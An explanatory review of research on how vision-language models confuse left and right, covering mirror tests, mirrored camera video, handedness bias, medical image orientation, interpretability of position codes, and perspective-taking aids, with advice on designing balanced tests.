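A person can use a mirror to find a smudge on their own face. *MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) adapts this idea for models. A simulated body with a coloured mark on it stands in front of a mirror. The model controls a hand, which it can move in six directions, and sees a new picture after each step. It succeeds if it gets the hand close enough to the mark using at most ten steps more than the shortest possible route.

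All four levels of difficulty use the same scene and differ only in the prompt. Guo and colleagues tested 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table shows success rates for three of the strongest.

| Level | What the prompt contains | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is a mirror; a step-by-step reasoning guide | 50.0% | 43.9% | 18.8% |
| 1 | There is a mirror | 9.1% | 24.2% | 27.3% |
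| 2 | No mention of a mirror | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | No mention of a mirror, or that the mark is on the model's own body | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |

People succeeded every time, while an agent moving at random succeeded 1.5% of the time. The percentages are consistent with 66 scenes per level, so Gemini's 3.0% at level 3 would be two successes.

The fall from level 1 to level 2 is the most informative result, because the two prompts differ only in whether they mention the mirror. Claude moved the hand closer to the mark on 62% of steps at level 1 but 27% at level 2, well below the random agent's 49%. Guo and colleagues attribute such scores to "mirror-self confusion", in which a model keeps aiming for the reflected body. Since the mirror is in front of the real body, each step toward the reflection moves the hand farther from the mark.

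Guo and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a lack of self-understanding. The level 2 results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models did not notice the mirror and reached for the mark where it appeared to be. Someone who mistook a mirror for a window would do the same without being confused about who they were.

In *MIRROR on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated room where they had to find out the colour of their own body and go to the matching cube. With a mirror, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right cube in 90.5% of trials. Without one, nothing in the room revealed the colour, yet the model named one in every trial when it could have answered "unknown". It chose the right cube in 52.4% of these trials, which Ziliotto and colleagues attribute to shortcuts or guessing. When the mirror was present but the prompt stated a false colour,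 it chose the right cube in only 14.3% of trials.

### When the picture itself may be mirrored

Software can mirror an image without a physical mirror. According to Android Developers, Android's automatic setting flips the front camera's output horizontally, but *MirrorMode* also lists options for apps to mirror every camera or none. iPhones mirror the preview but normally not the saved selfie, although users can change this. Most third-party social media apps keep the mirrored version, according to MacRumors.

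The user's preview may be a mirror image of the video the model receives. In the video app described in Haivision's *Front Camera Mirroring*, the mirroring setting affects only the preview, not the captured video. If a model received that video and described the salt as "on the left of the picture", a user with mirroring on would see it on the right of their screen.

Suppose a person faces the camera with one hand raised, against a plain wall.

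| Hand raised | Ordinary picture | Mirrored picture |
|---|---|---|
| Left | hand on the right of the picture | hand on the left of the picture |
| Right | hand on the left of the picture | hand on the right of the picture |

If a person facing the camera has a raised hand on the left of the picture, it is their right hand in an ordinary picture and their left hand in a mirrored one. Without text or another asymmetric cue, the two pictures can be identical, so any method that uses only the picture must give the same answer for both and get one wrong. If half of the pictures are mirrored, no model can do better than 50%.

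A mirrored video of someone waving their left hand can look exactly like an ordinary video of someone waving their right, and the same is true of someone reaching for the salt. More video of the same kind doesn't help a model tell the two apart. A depth map doesn't help either if it is flipped along with the picture, because the two stay consistent. An asymmetric feature such as a mole helps only if the model already has information about which cheek it is on.

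The correct answer for a flipped picture depends on what the flip represents. An earlier method of building matched sets treats a flipped picture as an ordinary photograph of a different kitchen, so the correct answer reverses. If a phone flips the picture, the kitchen and the correct answer stay the same. The image file can be identical in both cases, so the prompt has to state which one applies.

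Software that labels hands has to make the same assumption. Computer Vision News (2022) published sample code for the hand-tracking tool MediaPipe Hands that flips each image first "for correct handedness output". Without the flip, the tool would probably swap the left and right labels.

Two reflections cancel each other out. If a mirrored selfie video shows someone only in a wall mirror, their left hand looks like a left hand again. A model therefore needs to count the reflections, not just detect one.

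### Weak cues in ordinary photographs

Most photographs contain some hint of whether they are mirrored. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured how strong these hints are by training an image-recognition network to distinguish photographs from their flipped copies, a task on which guessing would score 50%. They trained it on Instagram pictures of people, then also tested it on more varied Flickr pictures.

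| How the researchers prepared the pictures | Instagram | Flickr |
|---|---|---|
| Resized | 92% | 57% |
| Randomly cropped | 80% | 59% |
| Randomly cropped, trained without text | 74% | 55% |

Part of the 92% came from traces of image compression near the edges, which random cropping made harder to use. A phone that flips video before compressing it would not leave reversed compression traces, so the lower scores with random cropping are more relevant to live video. Text was the strongest visible cue. Without it, the network relied on details such as watches, which people usually wear on the left wrist, and the side on which shirts button.

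These cues are only tendencies. A model that used a watch to decide whether a video was mirrored would swap left and right in its directions to someone who wears a watch on the right wrist. If half of the pictures were mirrored and a model's only mistakes were in detecting the flip, it would name the raised hand correctly as often as it judged the flip correctly. A model with 74% accuracy at detecting the flip would name the wrong hand about a quarter of the time.

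Hands alone give almost no clue about whether an image has been mirrored. Lin and colleagues call them "visually achiral" because left and right hands appear about equally often and each looks like the other's reflection. A hand holding a pencil is a weak clue, since most people are right-handed, but it would mislead a model if the person were left-handed.

The network is old, and a current vision-language model may use these cues better, but no model can recover information that a picture doesn't contain.

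### Pairing questions to answer with questions to ask

Tests can use this limit to check whether a model recognises when it lacks information. Each test uses the same picture of a person facing the camera, with the raised hand on the left of the picture, and changes only the text on their shirt or the information from the device. The question is "Which hand is the person raising?" The prompt also explains that the picture comes from a front camera and that some apps mirror their video. Without that explanation, a model could reasonably treat the picture as an ordinary photograph.

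| Text on the shirt | Information from the device | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| "SALT", readable | none | answer "right" |
| "SALT", reversed | none | answer "left" |
| none | none | ask |
| "OTTO" | none | ask |
| none | video not mirrored | answer "right" |
| none | video mirrored | answer "left" |

"OTTO" in plain capitals looks the same in a mirror, so it exposes a model that has learned to answer whenever it can read text, without checking whether the text reveals the picture's orientation. A model that always asks would handle only two of the six items correctly, as would one that always answers "right".

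Each set should also include a question that mirroring cannot affect, such as whether the raised hand is above the person's head. A model that asks about mirroring before answering this question has not understood why that information matters. How much credit to give for asking is part of the wider problem of scoring abstention.

The model's question should also establish whether the video is mirrored. Many users won't know whether their app mirrors the video it sends, so if someone wants to know which way to reach for the salt, the model could ask them to raise their left hand, then check which side of the picture it appears on. They could also hold a printed label up to the same camera. Switching to the rear camera would not work, because a phone may mirror only the front one.

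## Testing left and right on bodies

Suppose the cook reaches across their body with their right hand for salt on their left. The formula for directions places both the salt and the hand on the cook's left, but the hand is still their right hand. Whether a limb is left or right depends on which shoulder or hip it is attached to, not on where the limb is. To check that a learner lifted the correct hand, a model has to find the hand, follow the arm back to the body and work out which way the body faces.

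A model can also get many of these questions right without using the image, because most people are right-handed and nearly everyone's liver is on their right side. A test of body sides therefore has to distinguish answers based on the image from answers based on such regularities.

### Naming the part but not its side

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents Bio-VQA, a test that includes questions about 11,788 photographs of birds. In some questions, a coloured marker sits on a body part and the model has to name the part. In others, it has to say, for example, which of the bird's eyes are visible.

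The researchers measured how often models got left or right correct, counting only answers that named the correct body part. Of the 18 open-weight models (which anyone can download), 17 scored at or below chance, nine of them significantly below. The other model, Molmo2-8B from the Allen Institute for AI, chose the correct side 68.9% of the time.

Models also often chose the correct part on the wrong side of the body. The rate of these mirror errors ranged from 21.8% to 54.0% and tended to be higher in models that were stronger overall (rank correlation 0.75). According to Rayeed and colleagues, stronger models find the correct part and then actively choose the mirrored side.

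A simpler explanation for the rise is that models get better at recognising parts. The researchers compare the rate with a baseline of 20%, the rate expected from random choice among five options, so it seems to be a share of all answers. In that case, a model that always guesses the side will make more mirror errors as it gets better at recognising parts. The table assumes that one option is the correct part on the correct side, one is the same part on the other side, and three are other parts.

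| How often the model recognises the part | Correct | Mirror error | Another part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Half of the time | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Always | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The correlation suggests that stronger models are not much better than weaker ones at telling left from right, though it isn't evidence that they are worse. If side recognition had improved along with part recognition, mirror errors would not have risen so steadily.

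Guessing does not explain everything, though, because the highest rate is slightly above 50% and nine models did worse than chance on the side. They may have judged left and right from the camera's viewpoint rather than the bird's. When a bird in profile faces the left of the picture, the wing nearer the camera is its left wing, but that wing appears to the right of its head. A model that judged by position in the picture could call it the right wing, and would make the opposite mistake with a bird facing right. Separate scores for birds facing left and birds facing right would test this explanation.

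On the questions about which eye or other paired body part is visible, Molmo2-8B scored 71.1%, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 46.1% and InternVL3.5-8B scored 44.0%. Molmo2-8B was the only model explicitly trained to point at things, which may be why it did better. All three use the same language model, so the language model cannot account for the difference. But they differ in both their image encoders and their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pointing.

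Partial credit can hide left-right errors. Bio-VQA's graded score rates a left wing and a right wing as 88% similar because they are close together on the body. Human raters rejected such answers, and the researchers used exact matches for the results on left and right. A test of physical instructions should also use exact matches, because a learner who lifts the wrong arm has done the exercise incorrectly.

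Bio-VQA has no human scores for comparison, and the models answered without step-by-step reasoning. Its questions about body parts cover only birds, so they don't measure how often the same models mistake a person's left arm for the right.

### A preference for the right hand

Tashkovska, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *SOMA*, tested 37 models on videos of people doing everyday activities, with some questions about which hand the person uses. The camera is on the person's head, so the two share a view and the left hand usually enters from the left of the picture. An egocentric error would therefore usually give the correct answer, which makes these questions a good way to look for other causes of mistakes.

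| Correct answer | Average of 37 models | Average of five people |
|---|---|---|
| Right hand | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Left hand | 44.3% | 92.7% |

Every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro and EgoThinker-7B did better on right hands than on left hands. Left-hand accuracy ranged from 9.2% to 80.6%. The gap tended to be smaller in the strongest models, but it did not disappear.

The left-hand and right-hand scores are most informative when added together. If a model ignored the video and the wording gave no clue, the sum could be at most 100%, however strongly the model preferred one answer. The models' average scores add up to 123%, compared with about 183% for people. Models therefore get some information from the video, but far less than you would expect from their right-hand score alone.

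Tashkovska and colleagues suggest that models learned to prefer "right" from training videos, since about 90% of people are right-handed, and default to it when the visual evidence is weak. The wording of the questions is unlikely to be the main cause. Before human reviewers edited the questions, the researchers removed every one that at least two of four models answered correctly without the video.

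Written reasoning did not reliably make models look more carefully. When asked to reason step by step, four of five models did worse on the hand-use questions, by 6 to 17 points, and the fifth improved by one point. In one reasoning trace, Qwen3.8-27B wrote that both hands were acting, then discarded that observation on the assumption that the answer would be the hand doing the manipulating.

An unbalanced test set would hide this bias. The next table combines SOMA's scores for each hand to show how overall accuracy would change with the mix of questions.

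| Share of questions about right hands | Models | People | Always answering "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 91% | 50% |
| 75% | 70% | 91% | 75% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

A tester who collected ordinary videos could easily end up with 90% right hands. On that test, a program that always answered "right" would score as well as people. The models would seem to be 15 points behind people, but the gap on a balanced test is almost twice as large.

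An unbalanced set of actions can also make a model look biased. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used scenes from a simulated robot doing household tasks. In one version of the test, the model receives a list of the robot's actions and has to put shuffled pictures in the matching order. The researchers then work out which actions the model's order implies. GPT-5 mini's orderings turned 9.38% of left-hand changes into right-hand ones and 4.67% of right-hand changes into left-hand ones.

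Wang and colleagues interpret the difference as a strong right-handed bias. Such a bias would fit the SOMA results, and a preference for the word "right" could not have produced the errors directly, because the model answered with an order of pictures. But ordinary ordering mistakes could produce the same ratio if the robot used its right hand more often. Suppose the scenes contain 200 right-hand changes and 100 left-hand changes, and a model mistakenly swaps nine left-hand changes with nine right-hand ones. Its error rate would be 9% for the left hand and 4.5% for the right, even with no preference for either. SOMA's separate scores are stronger evidence because a mistake about one video does not affect the answer about another.

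### When anatomy supplies the answer

By convention, an abdominal CT slice or a frontal chest X-ray shows the patient's right side on the left of the image, much as if the patient were facing the viewer. "The right kidney" means the patient's right kidney, so swapping left and right gives the correct side of the image in the standard orientation, but the wrong side if someone has flipped it.

In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) tested four models on randomly rotated and flipped abdominal CT slices. They asked the models questions such as "Is the liver to the right of the stomach?" and told them to rely on the image, not on anatomy. They scored the left-right answers twice, once by where the organs were in the picture and once by where they normally are in the body.

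| Model | Correct for the picture | Matches normal anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 75.7% |
| Pixtral | 50.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| Janus Pro | 49.0% | 49.3% |

The second column shows that GPT-4o's answers followed a pattern, although all four models seem to be guessing if you look only at the first column. An answer based on anatomy is correct when left and right in the picture happen to match the body's, and wrong when the picture reverses them, so the successes and failures cancel out over many orientations.

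GPT-4o might instead have read the image and answered in the patient's frame, as a radiologist would. For a patient with ordinary anatomy, that gives the same answer as textbook anatomy. But the models also scored about 50% when the results included questions about "above" and "below", which don't depend on the patient's left and right. This makes it more likely that GPT-4o was not reading the organs' positions at all.

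A further experiment supports this. The researchers put letters on the organs, and GPT-4o scored about 60% when the question included both the organ names and the letters, but over 85% when it included only the letters. Pixtral improved from 55% to 76% in a similar comparison with coloured dots. Both models could compare two positions, but did so much less reliably when the question named organs whose usual positions they had learned. Janus Pro and Llama 3.2 did poorly even with markers on a blank white image, so their errors need a different explanation.

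These models are old, and newer ones do not all make the same mistakes. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, asked models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 to draw boxes around organs in medical images. Only some of the models confused left and right on what the study calls mirrored chest radiographs, and Chen and colleagues describe the problem as model-specific. The range of left-hand scores in SOMA and Molmo2-8B's result on birds also suggest that performance varies by model. A result from one model therefore does not show whether vision-language models in general can tell a body's sides apart, so each model and each new version needs its own test.

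In the same study, Chen and colleagues cropped the images for 589 anatomy questions to the correct region, which they expected to help if the models had trouble finding it. GPT-5.5's accuracy on questions with short, fixed answers fell from 84.8% to 66.8%, and GPT-5.1's fell from 60.9% to 59.9%. They attribute the loss to missing context, which often includes the cues that show which side is which. The questions covered much more than left and right, so the size of the drop does not measure side errors, but a test picture cropped to a knee may not show whether it is the left or the right.

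### Fingers and joints

A close-up of a hand is different, because the hand's shape can show whether it is a left or right hand. When the fingers point up, the answer depends on both the position of the thumb and whether the palm or the back of the hand faces the camera, as in the hand-laterality task for people.

| Position of the thumb in the picture | Back of the hand visible | Palm visible |
|---|---|---|
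| Left | right hand | left hand |
| Right | left hand | right hand |

If the fingers point down, every answer in the table reverses.

*HandVQA* (Sayem, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tests the kind of detail this judgement requires. A program uses measured 3D positions of 21 hand joints to generate more than 1.6 million multiple-choice questions about how far a finger bends, how far apart two joints are, and whether one joint is to the left of, above or in front of another. For the left, above and in-front questions, it leaves out pairs of joints with nearly the same position in the relevant direction, because people could reasonably disagree about them.

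Before additional training, the LLaVA, DeepSeek and Qwen-VL models in the study often did no better than guessing. They also tended to repeat one answer, such as "close" for distances. "Left" in these questions means left in the picture, so a model could correctly answer that the thumb is to the left of the little finger without being able to tell whether the picture shows a right hand or a left one. None of the five question types tests whether a model can identify which hand it is.

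Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, raised the HandVQA scores considerably, although questions about how joints bend remained difficult. Some of the improvement transferred to tasks outside the training, with accuracy rising by 10.33 percentage points on recognising gestures in pictures and by 2.63 points on recognising how hands interact with objects in videos.

This is evidence that the models learned something general about hands, but not that they learned to tell left from right, since a thumbs-up is the same gesture with either hand. Sayem and colleagues also found that doing well on one type of spatial question rarely meant doing well on the others, so models that improve at judging finger positions may not improve at telling the left side of a body from the right.

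Tashkovska and colleagues' own fine-tuning experiment leaves a similar gap. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on first-person videos raised its score on SOMA's questions about the body from 35.9% to 45.0%. Those questions cover posture and coordination as well as hand use, so the increase does not show whether the model got better at recognising left hands. Researchers would need to report left-hand and right-hand accuracy before and after training to find out.

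### Building a balanced test

A small set of pictures can help distinguish between the main shortcuts a model might use. The tester photographs the cook from the front and from behind. In each view, the cook holds out their right hand, once on its own side and once across the body. The whole arm must be visible so the model can trace it to the shoulder.

| View of the cook | Right arm | Right hand in the picture | Answer in the camera frame | Swap rule |
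|---|---|---|---|---|
| From behind | own side | right | right | right |
| From behind | across the body | left | left | left |
| From the front | own side | left | left | right |
| From the front | across the body | right | right | left |

The correct answer is "right" in every row. Flipping each picture adds four more in which the correct answer is "left" and the answers from both shortcuts are also reversed. Using the camera frame, applying the swap rule, or always answering "right" each gives four correct answers out of eight.

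The scores for each condition show which shortcut a model may be using. The swap rule gives the correct answer whenever the arm is on its own side and the wrong answer whenever it crosses the body, so it would get a perfect score on a test without crossed limbs. Using the camera frame gives correct answers on a different set of pictures. A model that always answers "right" gets every right hand correct and every left hand wrong. If credit were given only for sets with all eight answers correct, all three shortcuts would fail, and random guessing would pass one set in 256.

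Flipping each picture produces equal numbers of left and right hands, and each pair has the same lighting, pose and difficulty. The pictures should contain no writing, and the prompt should state that the video is not mirrored. Medical images need more care, because a flipped chest X-ray shows the heart on the unusual side. This could mean a display error or a rare patient whose organs are reversed, so the question has to specify which.

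The set should also include actions done with the less expected hand, such as left hands holding knives and pens, and right hands steadying bowls. If left hands only hold bowls while right hands cut and stir, a model can name the hand from the action alone. Similar sets for feet, knees and shoulders would show whether a model that recognises hands can also guide someone through an exercise. Side views should go in a separate set because the body can hide the far arm.

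Each picture also needs control questions about which body part is involved and which way the person faces. The question about left and right should specify whose perspective to use, as in "Is this the cook's own left hand or right hand?"

The results should give accuracy for left and right separately, with the number of questions for each. With 50 questions per side, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the test can detect a gap as large as the average in SOMA but not a gap of five points. With 200 per side, the margin is about 7 points.

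## Finding the cause of reversed answers and testing aids

Suppose a model tells a cook to reach right when the salt is on the cook's left. The model may have misplaced the salt, misjudged which way the cook faces, or given the direction from the camera's viewpoint instead of the cook's. To find out which, researchers can change one thing inside the model and check whether the answer changes. They can also supply missing information, such as which way the cook faces, and check whether the answer improves. A finished product can supply the same information as an aid.

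### From picture to answer

In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace how left and right get from an image to an answer:

1. The vision encoder cuts the image into patches. The pixels in a patch can contain a hint of direction, such as which way a cup handle points.
2. The encoder gives each patch a position code for its row and column. Without the code, it would process a patch in nearly the same way wherever the patch lay.
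3. The patches pass through a stack of processing blocks (32 in Qwen2.5-VL), in which each patch draws information from others.
4. The resulting visual tokens enter the language model row by row, with a second set of position numbers.
5. The language model combines the tokens with the question and answers.

The model could therefore tell left from right using the patches' content, the encoder's position code, or the order and numbering of the tokens in the language model. Flipping the image changes all three at once, so it can't show which one the model uses.

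The position code is easy to change separately. In Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder rotates the vectors for a patch by an angle proportional to its column number, so the interaction between patches in columns w and w′ depends on the offset w − w′. In an image W columns wide, the mirrored column number is W − 1 − w. The offset between two mirrored patches is

(W − 1 − w) − (W − 1 − w′) = −(w − w′)

so a patch three columns to the left now counts as three columns to the right, although no pixel has moved.

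### Mirroring only the position code

Cui and colleagues made this change and compared each model's answers with those it gave when the image was actually flipped. They used 383 two-option questions about whether one object is to the left or right of another.

| Model | Matches the flipped-image answer, normal code | Matches it, mirrored code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3% | 89.6% |
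| InternVL3-2B | 19.8% | 84.3% |

A smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, reached 87.5%, but it answered "left" so often that 46.0% of its answers already matched before the change.

Several controls suggest that the horizontal code matters specifically for left and right. Among questions that the three models in the table answered correctly for both the original and the flipped image, mirroring the code changed 88.5% to 95.4% of left-right answers but only 3.1% to 7.8% of up-down answers. Mirroring the language model's position numbers changed at most 2.5% of left-right answers. This second test is weak for Qwen2.5-VL because the change barely alters the calculation, but reordering the tokens also had little effect.

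With only two options, though, anything that confuses the model can flip its answer. Shifting the column numbers by half the image's width, wrapping around at the edges, flipped 77.6% to 84.0% of answers. But this shift also swaps the positions of objects a quarter and three quarters of the way across, so it doesn't measure confusion alone. Random shuffles of the columns are a better control. Shuffles that reversed the order of the two objects flipped 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points more answers than shuffles that kept the order, but the latter still flipped 16.6% to 43.5%. The 93.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B therefore reflects both a real reversal and some confusion.

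Questions with four options (left, right, on and under) distinguish the two better. Mirroring the code changed 72.1% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to the opposite direction, but 27.9% became "on" or "under", which a left-right reversal can't explain. Mirroring also lowered the two Qwen2.5-VL models' scores on counting questions by 15.6 and 18.3 points and left them unable to read a single printed word.

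### From the camera frame to the person's frame

All of these questions were in the camera frame, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. The formula a cos φ − b sin φ gives an object's side from the person's point of view. The study helps explain where a model gets a, the horizontal position in the picture, but the model also needs the depth b and the person's heading φ. The position code is therefore only one input to perspective taking, and the study does not explain how a model takes a perspective or why it fails to.

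Changing only the evidence for which way the cook is facing, while keeping the positions the same, would be a more useful experiment than repeating this one with questions about the cook's own left. A model that ignores the cook's viewpoint also reverses its answer to those questions when the picture is flipped, so the repeat would not show whether the model uses that viewpoint.

Even in the camera frame, a model can have information about where objects are and still use it incorrectly. When Cui and colleagues swapped the two objects in a question, 64% to 93% of the wrong answers stayed the same, although the correct answer had reversed. For example, a model might say that the cup is left of the plate and also that the plate is left of the cup. It may have attached the relation to the wrong object, or ignored the second object and answered based on where the first one appears in the picture.

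In *OrientSAM*, Fan, Yin and Li (2026) looked for the cause of errors in the person's frame. They divided questions from ViewSpatial-Bench into those where the person's frame and the camera frame give the same answer and those where they conflict. Eight models averaged 63.8% correct when the frames agreed and 39.9% when they conflicted. In the conflicting cases, the other 60.1% of answers matched the camera frame. Guessing between the two would give 50%, so the average preference for the camera frame was moderate. The preference depended on heading. Answers matched the camera frame 62.0% of the time when the reference person or object faced the camera and 41.5% of the time when it faced away.

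### What each aid supplies

If the heading is what models lack, supplying it should help. Four aids do this in different ways:

- Perspective tokens, which Leonard and Murray (2026) introduce in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, are new vocabulary items for position and orientation. The model learns to write them before it answers.
- Abstract Perspective Change (APC) supplies a rough 3D scene. Lee, Je and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind COMFORT, describe it in *Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation*. Separate programs estimate where the objects are and which way the person faces. APC then redraws the scene from the person's viewpoint, with a coloured cube for each object.
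- Imagined views are pictures that the model generates of the scene from the new viewpoint. Bigverdi, Li and colleagues (2026) test them in *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*.
- LeRF, from Xiao and colleagues, trains a model to predict the person's front, left and up directions. A simple program draws them on the original image as red, green and blue arrows, and the model looks at the image again before answering.

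The table compares each aid with its own base model. The gains aren't comparable between aids, because the base models and questions differ.

| Aid and base model | Test | Base model | With the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective tokens, LLaVA-1.5-13B | computer-generated figures | 50% | 90% |
| | photographs | 40% | 62% |
| APC, Qwen2.5-VL | left or right, computer-generated scenes | 43.3% | 89.7% |
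| | left or right, photographs | 35.0% | 72.8% |
| Imagined views, BAGEL | simulated rooms like those in training | 40.3% | 96.8% |
| | rooms from another simulator | 62.7% | 87.0% |
| LeRF, Qwen3.5-9B | viewpoint of a person or object | 47.1% | 54.0% |
| | imagined observer | 44.6% | 55.7% |
| | object's direction from a person | 65.5% | 74.2% |

The first two rows are for "rotation tokens", which encode each object's position and the direction it faces. Leonard and Murray also tested "embodiment tokens", which record where a person's shoulders and hips are in the picture. These raised the score on computer-generated figures to at least 95%, but a model may learn little more from them than the swap rule. The method calculates an angle from the line between the shoulders in the flat image. For someone standing upright at camera height, that line is nearly horizontal, so the angle comes out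 at about 0° or 180° whichever way the person faces.

The test with computer-generated figures would not expose this shortcut. The base model scored 100% when the figure's left and right matched the camera's and 0% when they were reversed, so a model that only learned when to reverse its answer would answer every question correctly.

There is better evidence that APC works at intermediate angles. Lee and colleagues rendered 60 scenes from 20 evenly spaced angles. On left-right questions, the unaided models were almost perfect when the heading difference was near 0° and got much worse as it grew, while APC's accuracy stayed high throughout.

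APC can also describe the transformed scene as a list of coordinates. On left-right questions in computer-generated scenes, the list scored 88.7%, about as well as the cubes. On questions about which way an object faced, the list scored 62.0% and the cubes scored 88.3%. The researchers attribute the list's lower score to simple logical errors in handling the numbers.

*Allocentric Perceiver* uses only text in its final step, without the photograph. Wang and colleagues chose this design after testing Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a set of questions with the images removed. Its accuracy fell by 14.8 points on questions in the camera frame but rose by 1.1 points on those in other frames. The rise is too small to show that the images reduced accuracy for other viewpoints, but they apparently provided no net benefit there.

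### Separating the aid from the training

Most of these aids involve extra training on spatial questions, which could improve the answers by itself. Bigverdi and colleagues tested this by also training BAGEL on the questions and answers alone. It scored 97.5% in the familiar rooms, slightly more than with imagined views, and 82.0% in the new ones. Training on answers therefore accounts for about 19 points of the 24-point improvement in new rooms, and imagined views for 5. The questions were about where an object would be after the camera moved and turned, so they did not require working out which way a person was facing.

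For LeRF, drawing the arrows also adds little to the overall score. On all of OmniSpatial's perspective-taking questions, the base model scored 52.8%, the full system scored 58.0%, and a version with the same two stages of training but no arrows scored 57.2%. Training the model to predict a person's axes seems to help even when the axes aren't drawn. Drawing them may help more with imagined observers, because the arrows give the model something to refer to when there is no person to look at. Accuracy on those questions rose from 49.4% to 55.7% with the arrows, but that is a difference of only about five questions out of 83.

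Leonard and Murray trained a comparison model on the same information in ordinary words. They conclude that special tokens are necessary to overcome egocentric bias fully. On the computer-generated figures, the model with rotation tokens scored 90% and the comparison model 88%, a difference consistent with one answer out of 40. Embodiment tokens had a clearer advantage on those figures, but ordinary words worked better on photographs. The content of the added information probably matters more than its format.

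*OrientSAM* shows most clearly that the heading itself makes a difference. It takes an estimated heading from a separate program and encodes it with sines and cosines, so that 359° and 1° count as nearly the same direction. Fan and colleagues added the parts one at a time and tested them on questions about an object's direction from a person's viewpoint.

| Version | Correct |
|---|---|
| Base model | 34.6% |
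| Extra training, no heading | 42.1% |
| Extra training and heading | 74.3% |
| The same, with heading taught before reasoning | 85.0% |

Ordinary training added less than 8 points, while the heading added another 32. This is strong evidence that the base model could not get a usable heading from the picture by itself.

### When the aid is wrong

An aid can also introduce errors. Xiao and colleagues rotated LeRF's arrows 90° counterclockwise before giving them to the model. Overall accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.1%, with the largest drop, 8 points, for imagined observers. A model that followed the arrows completely should have lost much more. LeRF therefore seems to use the arrows only partly, which limits both the harm from wrong arrows and the benefit from correct ones.

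Imagined views lowered accuracy more on path tracing, where the model is given a map with a marked path and must identify which object a walker would see on one side at the midpoint. After training with imagined views, BAGEL scored 61.1% when it answered directly and 50.4% when it generated a picture first. It scored 86.7% when the researchers gave it the true view instead, so it could use an accurate picture but was misled by the ones it generated.

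A realistic picture of another person's view can be a worse aid than a crude one. Lee and colleagues used the program ViewCrafter to generate a full view from the person's position. With these views, accuracy on left-right questions about photographs was 28.4%, compared with 35.0% for the unaided model and 72.8% with APC's coloured cubes. The cubes lack realistic detail but keep the objects' estimated positions.

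APC did not help every model. When Xiao and colleagues combined it with the newer Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy on an object's direction from a person's viewpoint fell from 65.5% to 37.5%. Accuracy on camera-frame questions, which need no change of viewpoint, fell from 80.2% to 42.2%. Fan and colleagues, however, report 72.6% for APC on the same person-viewpoint task. The two groups may have connected the parts differently. A stronger base model leaves less room for improvement, but that cannot explain why APC scored about half as high in one study as in the other. A published gain for an aid is therefore poor evidence about a product that combines it with another model.

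Aids can also reduce accuracy on questions that the model could already answer. With embodiment tokens, accuracy on photographs of people whose left and right matched the camera's fell from 83% to 58%, although that is probably only three questions out of 12. LeRF guards against this problem by first checking whether a question needs another viewpoint. It drew arrows for only 2.9% of camera-frame questions, compared with more than 84% of the others. Its camera-frame accuracy still fell by 5.9 points, from 80.2% to 74.3%. Unnecessary arrows can explain at most half of that drop, so the training probably caused the rest.

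*AlloSpatial* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent models from trusting faulty tools. Its system builds a map from video or several photographs. The model first states its own hypothesis and decides whether it needs the map, then compares the map with the images. Gemini 3 Pro's overall score rose from 55.2% to 61.0%, but its score on one of the eight question types fell from 71.3% to 57.7%. The questions were about room layouts and routes, so the results do not show whether the same checks would catch an error in a person's heading.

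### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Asking a model to write out its reasoning is the simplest aid, since it needs no new tool. It did not help models on FlipSet, which asks what a toy monkey sees on a card. But it did help in some other tests. OpenAI's reasoning models partly recovered at large heading differences in the tests with a rotating figure, and Claude Sonnet 5 did better on one task about a person's viewpoint when it reasoned more.

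The choice of models explains some of this. FlipSet tested publicly available models, many of them small, while OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to reason at length. Prompting an ordinary model to show its reasoning does not give it that training. The models given FlipSet's control questions could also barely rotate a string when told to, so most could not perform rotation as a step in their reasoning.

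The tasks also differ, since swapping two words was enough to give the view from the back of a table but doesn't solve a FlipSet item. Written reasoning nearly doubled Cosmos-Reason1-7B's score on the table task, though the model is no larger than many tested on FlipSet. None of these studies tested the same models on both tasks with and without reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the tasks.

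Training a model to reason in writing can leave it less accurate than training it on answers alone. In the familiar rooms, BAGEL scored 97.5% after learning from answers alone, but 83.1% after learning to describe the new view in words. Writing did help the word-trained model, whose score fell to 78.3% when it had to answer without writing anything.

### Testing the whole system and its parts

A tester should evaluate the whole system as users will receive it, with the same model, aid, prompt and reasoning setting. Response time also matters, because a cook who asks where the salt is would not wait six minutes for an answer. In Xiao and colleagues' measurements on one graphics processor, LeRF took an average of 52 seconds per question, its base model took 77 and APC took 368.

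The final answer alone does not show whether an error came from the aid, so the tester should also score the aid's output. The researchers checked whether LeRF found the right place in the picture and whether all three arrows pointed in the right direction. In pictures of people, all three arrows were within 30° of the correct direction 70.1% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the base model.

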